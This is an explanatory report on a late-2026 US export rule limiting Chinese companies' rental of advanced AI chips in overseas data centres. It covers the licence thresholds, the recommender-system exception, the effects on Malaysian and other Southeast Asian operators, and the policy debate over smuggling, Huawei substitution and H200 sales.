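Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in any foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 758 Nvidia H100s, which draw roughly one megawatt. The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but excludes US-headquartered companies from this requirement. BIS reviews applications for the data-centre licence case by case, so the rule restricts the rental trade without banning it.

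### Earlier US rules and drafts

For most of two decades, BIS treated renting computing power as outside its authority. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Biden administration tried to limit how many chips each country could have. Its AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide, and for the parameters of some of the most capable closed AI models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* lists the main exceptions, which covered 18 allies, chip manufacturing, small orders and approved data-centre companies. A small buyer could have imported up to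 about 1,700 H100s a year, or 26.9 million in total processing performance (TPP), the US rules' measure of a chip's speed.

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on a draft rule that would have required licences for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand. Companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping without a licence for the first few months. Malaysia introduced its own export permit within two weeks of the report, and the US government never issued the rule.

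BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries but did not deal with rentals. It spared "bona fide operators" of data centres but, as Holland & Knight (2026) point out, did not define the term. A data-centre operator with a Chinese parent therefore could not be sure that it was spared.

### A BIS rule written by other departments

On 12 November 2026 The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was close to issuing restrictions on remote access, which could help it answer its critics. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule a few days later. In an unusual step, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of"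 the Treasury and the National Security Council.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had never seen that happen before. The wording fits the public dispute over Megaspeed, in which the Treasury secretary blamed Commerce for acting too slowly. It also leaves some doubt about how BIS will use its discretion, since BIS must now judge licence applications under a rule it did not write.

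The timing was awkward for Nvidia and China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a longtime opponent of tighter chip controls, was temporarily out of office. President Trump was about to travel to Asia and meet Xi Jinping, as the South Korean outlet iNews24's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026) notes.

### The licence for data centres with Chinese customers

The new data-centre licence applies worldwide and depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a data centre in Norway or Japan needs a licence on the same terms as one in Johor. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead introduces the rule as a limit on sales to data centres in arms-embargoed countries. The rule covers exports and movements abroad, so it appears not to apply to chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States.

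AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. The legal method is less direct. BIS still controls the chips themselves, but it now makes their use for large Chinese customers a reason to require a licence. The main provisions work as follows:

- **Knowledge.** A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that serves Chinese customers above the limit. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability.
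- **Indirect access.** The rule also covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary. Renting through a Singapore subsidiary does not help, because the location of the ultimate parent counts too.
- **Linked sites.** An operator must add together data centres that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. It can't stay under the limit just by spreading one cluster over several buildings.
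- **Changes of use.** If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after its chips arrive, it needs a licence at that point. This applies even to an owner that bought the chips second-hand.
- **Foreign-made servers.** US rules often exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of US parts. Morrison Foerster explain that this exemption does not apply here, so building US-origin chips into a foreign server does not free them from the control.

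The change-of-use provision lets BIS act when no hardware crosses a border. US export law already regulates an "in-country transfer", which includes a change in an item's use within one foreign country. A neocloud in Johor might import 2,000 H100s for Malaysian banks and later rent 1,000 of them to a developer in Beijing. The neocloud would need a licence for the new use, even though the chips would stay in the same racks.

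Data centres must also check who their customers are and whether any are under direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, which is more than Malaysian law requires.

Colocation landlords' obligations are less clear. YTL says the rule does not affect its colocation business, but the Bureau of Industry and Security lists the "operator of the overseas data center" among those that may need a licence after a change of use. YTL may still be right, since a landlord runs the building but not the servers, but the wording makes this less certain than its statement suggests.

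### The exception for recommender systems

The data-centre licence does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social-media users. BIS excluded them because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security as training or running advanced AI models.

If ByteDance rents 5,000 H100s to choose TikTok videos, the supplier can leave those chips out of its licence calculation, provided that the system meets the rule's conditions. If ByteDance uses the same chips to train a chatbot, the supplier needs a licence. In Southeast Asia, the exclusion could most benefit ByteDance, which runs TikTok there, and Alibaba, which runs Lazada.

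The supplier may struggle to tell these uses apart because its billing records do not show what the chips compute. Recommendation demand also falls when users are asleep, which would leave chips free for other work. A careful supplier will probably want written assurances, separate machines for recommendation work, and perhaps the right to inspect how the customer uses them.

### How many chips 12 million TPP allows

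The limit is 12,000,000 TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s.

Some chips score differently at different bit lengths, and US rules use the highest result. In the GB200 rack, each Blackwell chip scores 40,000 at 4, 8 or 16 bits. Each chip in the newer GB300 has the same 16-bit speed but is 50% faster at 4 bits, which raises its score to 60,000.

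| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit | Equivalent in 72-chip racks | Approximate IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 758 | Not sold in such racks | 1 MW |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 | 0.5 MW |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 | 0.4 MW |

Without the data-centre licence, a data centre could therefore rent Chinese customers at most four full GB200 racks or two full GB300 racks. The GB300 counts for more even when a customer trains at 16 bits and gets no benefit from its extra speed at 4 bits.

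These amounts are tiny compared with the computing capacity of the large campuses. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor has roughly 770 times the capacity allowed under the limit, so a single Chinese tenant could exceed the limit by renting about 0.13% of the campus's capacity.

Every Southeast Asian rental with a known chip count would also exceed the limit. ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani was nearly 120 times the limit. Even the smallest, the Malaysian cluster for which four engineers brought data in suitcases, was just over three times the limit if its chips were H100s.

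A Chinese company could still do useful work below the limit. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model. On 758 H100s, the same training would take about five months, compared with about two on DeepSeek's own cluster. Leading models now need much more computing power than V3 did, so the limit is a greater obstacle for companies trying to match them.

Operators may also disagree about whether to count Chinese customers separately or together, because different parts of the rule's introduction refer to computing power for "an entity" and for "companies" with Chinese headquarters. Five Chinese customers with 200 H100s each would be under the limit if counted separately but over it if counted together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider addressing the threshold and the method of adding up sites in their public comments, due by 19 January 2027.

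### The licence for Southeast Asia and Brazil

BIS imposed the country licence because of the risk of diversion. Whether a licence is required depends on where the chips are going, whatever the customers' nationality, so a Malaysian company now needs one to import advanced chips even if it will use them only for Malaysian hospitals.

An exporter that relies on the exclusion for US-headquartered companies must file reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The exclusion applies only to the country licence. Oracle can therefore import chips to Batam without that licence, but it still needs a data-centre licence if it rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies.

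The examples below show how the two licences interact. None of the chip buyers in them is Chinese-owned, because Chinese-owned buyers have needed a licence since 2023.

| What the company does | Data-centre licence | Country licence |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian neocloud imports chips for Malaysian customers | No | Yes |
| The same company imports 1,000 H100s for a Chinese AI developer | Yes | Yes |
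| It imports 1,000 H100s for TikTok recommendations | No, if the system qualifies for the exception | Yes |
| Oracle imports chips to Batam for US customers | No | No, with reports |
| Oracle imports 1,000 H100s to Batam for a Chinese AI developer | Yes | No, with reports |
| A Japanese neocloud imports 1,000 H100s to Japan for Tencent's AI research | Yes | No |

The rule also affects companies that design chips. Factories must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has given designers in countries that now need chip licences fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Malaysian or Singaporean start-up could therefore find it harder to have an advanced chip made in Taiwan, even if it has no Chinese customers.

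Server factories may fare better, because BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept its exception for developing, producing and storing advanced chips. The exception may allow factories in Johor, including Wiwynn's and Super Micro's, to keep receiving chips without applying for a licence each time, though each company will have to check whether its work qualifies.

### Existing rentals and the dispute over past ones

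Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS warns that they may otherwise "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can finish by 21 December 2026 if they meet certain conditions.

The warning about future restrictions is weaker than a direct order to stop. A data centre that rented its chips to a Chinese tenant before 19 November and still does so has not changed how they are used, which may be why BIS wrote a separate provision for existing rentals. A neocloud that plans to keep expanding can hardly risk losing its supply of US chips, but the warning matters less to one that expects to close when its current servers wear out.

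It is also unclear how many licences BIS will grant, or how quickly. A supplier could apply promptly and have no answer by the deadline.

The rule has also started a dispute over whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions on this point "significant but contestable". BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension" of existing ones.

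In its May guidance, BIS restated that sellers need a licence when advanced chips are "for" companies headquartered in China, but the meaning of "for" could be disputed. US officials could argue that a neocloud buys chips for a Chinese company when it orders them to fill that company's contract. Indosat, for example, reportedly secured INF Tech as a customer before buying its 32 racks. The deposits from Alibaba's subsidiary Apex could raise a similar question about Megaspeed's purchases.

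Neoclouds have a strong reply, because BIS wrote in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing was not subject to its rules. A company that relied on those opinions and kept control of its own servers could reasonably have thought it was the buyer. Much of the new rule would also be unnecessary under the broader reading, since many large rentals would already have needed a licence. The government's position would be stronger where the tenant paid for the chips in advance and held rights over them.

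### Early effects on business

By 5 December, companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business since the rule, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by AIAIAI.FYI. If that is the value of rental contracts, it would pay for about 40,000 B300 chips for five years at late-November hourly prices, or more at the discounts large customers get. That is slightly more chips than ByteDance planned to rent from Aolani. But the delayed contracts may still go ahead once the suppliers have licences.

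Nvidia's reported halt to AI server shipments had a more immediate effect, because it also hit customers that may qualify for licences. The halt could be brief if Nvidia is only checking how to comply. If licence applications take months, new data centres will be built and connected to power but have no chips to install.

YTL Power's share price fell before the rule took effect, when investors had reason to worry about both the Megaspeed scandal and the coming restrictions. The fall is therefore harder to attribute to the rule, and it does not show the effect of the scandal or the restrictions alone.

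Lenders have held up some financing for Malaysian data centres, and the licence deadline gives them a reason to wait until mid-February, when they will know more about which tenants can stay. After that, borrowers without licences may find it harder to explain how they will repay.

Some of the roughly 700 MW that reportedly serves the Chinese market from Malaysia is not at risk, because it runs ordinary servers, recommendation systems or chips that the rule does not cover. The amount that needs a licence could still be large, since a tenant reaches the limit with about half a megawatt of GB200s.

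The rule's effect on rental prices is not yet clear. The hourly price of a B300 fell by about 7% between the end of October and late November. Some suppliers may have cut prices because they expected to lose Chinese tenants, but one month's change could have other causes. A shortage of new chips in Southeast Asia could push prices up there, at least for customers that do not need the data-centre licence.

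SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese AI companies may train more models in China and use foreign data centres to serve users. That would reverse the earlier pattern of training in Southeast Asia and running the finished models at home. This would make sense under the new limit, because a company can serve users from several small, unconnected sites, whereas a large training run needs many chips working closely together.

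### Responses in Asia

Malaysia's government has asked Washington to clarify the rule. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg shortly before the rule's release that it would reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new data centres. He expected Malaysia to suffer most, but Thailand and Indonesia to be affected too. His forecast fits the fact that Malaysia has the most capacity and a large share of it serves Chinese customers.

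Thailand's central bank has been less worried about the rule's likely effect. In Indonesia, the clearest test of that effect will be the campus that Firmus plans to open on Batam in early 2027, which leaves little time to get licences for the first chips.

The rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies. BIS plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export-control system. Singapore's policy is not to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. If Washington regards that as tolerating evasion, Singapore may have to choose between changing the policy and risking further restrictions.

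Chinese companies that reserved foreign capacity before the rule may still lose access to the chips in February unless their suppliers obtain licences. Tencent could also lose capacity outside Southeast Asia, because it rents from a cloud company in Japan.

### Bills in Congress

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as "an important step" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Members of Congress had been trying for several years to give BIS clearer authority over rented computing power.

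The Remote Access Security Act is the bill closest to the rule. It would amend the main US export-control law so that BIS could regulate a foreign customer's access to a chip as well as the chip's movement and use. This would give BIS a firmer legal basis for the new rule if a cloud company challenged it in court. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. The House passed the current version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

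Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips. That would help investigators find diverted hardware, but it would not identify a remote user, because a rented chip stays where its owner installed it. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

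## Whether tighter controls on the hubs help or backfire

Losing rented chips would probably slow some Chinese AI developers in 2027, because Chinese factories cannot yet make enough chips to replace them. The delay would more likely last months than years, and smuggling or licensed sales to China could shorten it. Much of the policy dispute is about whether the delay is worth the cost to US chip companies and the countries that host the data centres.

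### Three positions on renting

Supporters of closing the rental trade argue that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US controls (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants tighter limits on Chinese use of foreign clouds, on smuggling and on legal chip sales (ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026), Bresnick, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen call the November rule "long-overdue" and think it can help US developers extend their lead.

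*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note from Rhodium Group, places Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, in this camp too. In Rhodium's account, Anthropic and its allies believe the United States has a limited time to use its lead in computing power. They also want to slow the development of the most powerful AI at home, which Rhodium thinks is viable only if China slows down too.

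Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of tighter controls, argues that they would speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American ones. Defenders of renting add that it earns money for US companies, and that suppliers can watch what customers do and cut them off.

A compromise would allow rentals under licence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Washington think tank, has called for stronger checks on the identity and ownership of companies that rent computing power. Other proposals would verify where chips are or audit how much computing each customer does. As written, the November rule is close to this position, because BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts recommender systems. But the rule will work like a ban if BIS refuses nearly every application.

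The Remote Access Security Act also leaves open the choice between a ban and licences, so it can attract supporters of either. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names two Republicans and two Democrats backing the Senate version.

### How much Chinese AI depends on rented chips

IFP estimates that Chinese companies can use about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including about 1 million rented abroad. In October, before the new rule, it expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. Renting would have provided 43% of the growth.

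On IFP's figures, cutting off all chip rentals would greatly slow the growth of China's computing power but not reverse it. China would still have about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, more than it has now with rented chips included. IFP favours tighter controls, and nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent, but ChinaTalk also counts remote access among the largest parts of China's computing power.

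Some developers depend on rented chips far more than these averages suggest. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases, but people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. This is the most direct evidence of dependence so far, but it comes from anonymous sources describing the company's own forecast. The forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule allows for licences and does not restrict small rentals.

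Z.AI's delays are harder to attribute to chips. Its next flagship model, with about 3 trillion parameters, was already late, partly because US companies had cracked down on distillation (training on their models' answers). In the meantime Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models roughly three to four times that size.

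This kind of progress supports the argument that Chinese developers learn to manage with fewer chips when chips are short. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on China, describes several of their methods. Some models use only part of their parameters for each piece of text, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have both found ways for a model to handle long documents with less computation. But Chinese developers have published much of this work, so American companies, which have many more chips, can use it too.

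It is also unclear how Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model. According to *White House* (Stan, 2026), a White House official said in July 2026 that the company had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled US models. Jensen Huang disagreed. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead links the model to chips that Chinese companies rent legally abroad. If Moonshot used smuggled chips, closing the rental trade would not have stopped it.

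### What a delay would be worth

More computing power has not given the United States a proportionate lead. IFP puts the US advantage in computing power for training at about 16 times, yet it estimates that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, partly because of distillation. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. If the two figures measure the same thing, the chip controls and the action against distillation would together add up to about two and a half months to the US lead.

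Whether that matters depends on how AI develops. Rhodium traces the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If models can soon build their successors without human help, a lead of a few months could be decisive. If the effects come gradually, as Huang expects, China could lose the same few months and still catch up. Evidence about data centres cannot show how AI will develop, so people who accept all the figures above can still disagree about the policy.

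*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, raises a different objection to measuring success by national totals. It argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one leading developer, and probably already has enough to match American training runs of about 100,000 GPUs. On this view, closing the rental trade would mostly hurt smaller companies such as Moonshot. The argument is weaker now that leading models need more computing power. Beijing would also have to take the chips from other Chinese companies, which need them to serve customers.

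### How quickly Chinese chips could replace them

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend series. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, generously, that the company will make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's is growing faster. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, cannot buy the equipment it needs for more advanced chips. Epoch AI considers the main obstacle to higher output to be a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

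David Feith, in an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. At 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's entire 2026 output would therefore replace about 15% to 40% of the chips that IFP thinks Chinese companies rent. Huawei's chips are not spare either, because China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, according to Bresnick et al.

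Huawei is making progress. It has brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027, and says it has put more than 1,000 of its large AI systems into service. In February it said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. But Nvidia cannot sell its best products there, and a larger share of that market does not mean Huawei can supply the computing power that developers would lose.

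Huang's argument is more plausible over several years. A company that loses access to rented chips may order from Huawei, and more orders make it easier for Huawei and its suppliers to pay for new factories. Before the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were already shifting spending from Nvidia to domestic chips.

There is less past evidence that access to American chips holds Huawei back. In 2024 Nvidia legally delivered about 1 million GPUs to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei still made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year and was reportedly aiming for 400,000 Ascend chips.

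Rhodium estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under each of two US policies. One would channel Chinese rentals through US hyperscalers. The other would enforce strict limits on rentals and smuggling and end H200 sales to China.

| US policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
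|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US hyperscalers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict limits | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is right that strict limits would turn slow growth in Chinese chip output into fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and the lead in 2027 would be larger under strict limits. On these figures, the backlash could cancel the benefit of strict limits by 2030 but would not leave the United States with a smaller lead than the alternative would. However, the comparison favours strict limits because it assumes that the United States can also suppress smuggling.

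### What the United States gains from renting

Renting chips has an advantage over selling them because a customer can be cut off, but this works only before the customer finishes its model and copies it home. The threat also has to be credible. If Washington never cuts anyone off because it does not want to lose the revenue, customers' dependence gives it little influence.

Monitoring could be a second advantage, especially if suppliers had to keep usage records and hand them over, as supporters of licensing want.

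If the million H100-equivalents that IFP estimates were all B300s, they would amount to about 400,000 chips and rent for about $25 billion a year at late-November prices, before discounts. But much of that rent would go to cloud companies outside the United States. Nvidia is paid when it sells a chip, and it loses that sale only if no other customer wants the chip.

### Selling H200s to China while restricting their rental

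The United States now allows some of the chips it does not want Chinese companies to rent freely abroad to go to China itself. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed licence applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. ServerNews describes three of the conditions:

- The exporter must show that the sale will not leave US customers short of chips.
- The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with US export rules.
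- The chips must be available for independent testing in the United States.

China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s in January, but it is also trying to do without American chips, as Rhodium notes.

An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. If all 400,000 arrived, they would provide computing power equal to about 40% of what IFP thinks Chinese companies rent, and no American supplier could switch them off. Yet a data centre in Johor now needs a licence to rent 1,000 of the same chips to a developer in Beijing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had said in February that reopening H200 sales while Congress moved to restrict cloud access "sent mixed signals" about what the United States wanted.

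The government's best defence is that it lets China buy only older chips, whereas Chinese companies can rent the newest ones abroad. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a reported plan to sell chips about 18 months behind the best available. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier defended sales of the weaker H20 by calling it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. That reasoning would justify limiting rentals of Blackwells, but the November rule also counts the older H100s and H200s.

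An older American chip can still be better than anything made in China. The H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, according to AI Frontiers. Huawei has since released the Ascend 950PR, but Feith says it lags behind even the H100.

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* argues that H200 sales would add to China's computing power and do little to slow its own chip industry, because Huawei cannot meet domestic demand. By the same logic, if Huawei can sell everything it makes, Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia take few orders away from it.

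It makes little sense to be stricter about renting a chip than about selling the same chip permanently. The United States could remove the inconsistency by ending H200 sales, as IFP's argument implies, or by readily licensing rentals of the same chips. Tang reports that one Senate proposal would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China.

### Where the demand could go

The data-centre licence applies worldwide except in the United States, so Chinese companies cannot avoid it by moving from Malaysia to another foreign country. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A large move there seems unlikely, since US agencies could watch those sites more easily. Such a move would weaken a policy meant to limit China's computing power but help one meant to keep that computing under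 supervision.

Smuggling is a more serious risk, and by Epoch AI's median estimate it is already a large source of China's computing power. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million by early November, a week before BIS announced its rule. Higher prices attract more smugglers but also mean fewer Chinese developers can afford the chips.

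The rule may even supply smugglers with chips. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. Most buyers may be legitimate, but second-hand chips are harder for Nvidia to trace than new ones. When a customer rents chips in Johor, the chips stay there, so ending rentals without tracking the hardware could replace some legal remote access with illegal diversion of chips.

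Many Chinese developers also reach foreign users legally without renting chips, by publishing their models for other companies to run. Bresnick and his co-authors count at least 16 providers outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. The rule does not normally affect these providers, because the company using the chips is not Chinese. Closing the rental trade therefore restricts training more than the spread of finished Chinese models.

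### Whether BIS can run a licensing system

BIS's new rule is less than three weeks old, so older cases are the best guide to how well the agency will enforce it, and they are not encouraging. BIS took 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed after inspecting it, and in August 2026 the agency was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also notes that the rule leaves open how officials will measure its success.

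The proposed ownership checks would catch simple cases, such as ByteDance renting through its subsidiary Spring, but would work less well against a front company with independent owners. Location checks would help only against diversion. Limits on how customers use rented machines would be the hardest to enforce, because a customer could rent machines for recommending videos and then train a smaller model on them.

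BIS does not need to find every violation for tighter controls to work. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one cluster, and relatively few companies can supply that many. Most of them also need more chips from Nvidia, so they have a lot to lose if BIS catches them. Nvidia's 49% cap on its partners' Chinese business and its reported halt to shipments suggest that it has become cautious too.

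That caution makes the rule easier to enforce, but it also delays customers who have nothing to do with China. Slow licensing would lengthen those delays, especially under the separate licence for shipments to Southeast Asia and Brazil.

Rhodium's hyperscaler option would leave BIS with only a handful of companies to supervise, all of which already have large compliance departments. This option would probably be the most practical form of licensed rental for Washington, but it would take business from Malaysian and Singaporean neoclouds.

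### Whether host countries would turn to Huawei

Malaysia briefly appeared to choose Chinese chips in May 2025. Bloomberg reported that the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, had announced plans to install 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI hardware by 2026. A day later her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without explanation. Malaysia's trade ministry said the project was private and the government had not endorsed it, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

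David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took the announcement as a sign that China was ready to export a complete alternative to American AI technology. The retreat suggests Malaysia was not ready to risk its access to American chips. BIS had warned companies a week earlier about the legal risks of using Ascend chips.

The project was also small. If a unit was a single 910C chip, all 3,000 would have equalled about 2,300 H100s, or 0.4% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates for DayOne's Nusajaya campus. If each unit was a server with eight chips, the share would have been about 3%.

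Huawei is unlikely to replace Nvidia in Southeast Asia in the next year or two, because it would have to divert chips from Chinese customers who already want more than it can make. Beijing could still supply a few prominent projects abroad for political reasons. So far, operators seem to be seeking new customers rather than Huawei chips. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are approaching US clients to replace Chinese demand.

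The two licences in the US rule probably carry different risks. Governments in the region can accept limits on Chinese tenants if other customers rent the space. They have more reason to look for another supplier if their own banks, hospitals and universities cannot get American chips on time. Licensing local users quickly would reduce that risk without giving Chinese developers more computing power.

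### What could be visible within a year

BIS's licensing decisions on existing rentals should provide some of the earliest evidence of the controls' effects. Suppliers have until February 2027 to obtain licences for these rentals. Changes in Johor's vacancy rates, rental prices and the black-market price of chips in China could follow within months. None of these would by itself show that Chinese AI had slowed down.

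Moonshot's release dates offer a better test. Kimi K3 was out by July 2026, so on the company's usual schedule the next major model would be due around January 2027. Moonshot could have done most of that model's training before the rule. The release after it, normally due in mid-2027, will be more useful for judging the effect of losing rented chips. A delay would still not prove that the rule caused it, because the action against distillation has already slowed at least one Chinese developer.

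The effect on China's chip industry will take longer to judge. New factories take years to build and equip, and Huawei planned its 2027 chips before BIS issued the rule. An early success for the Ascend 960DT would therefore be weak evidence that the rule had backfired. Host countries will also be slow to change suppliers, since their current servers should last several more years.
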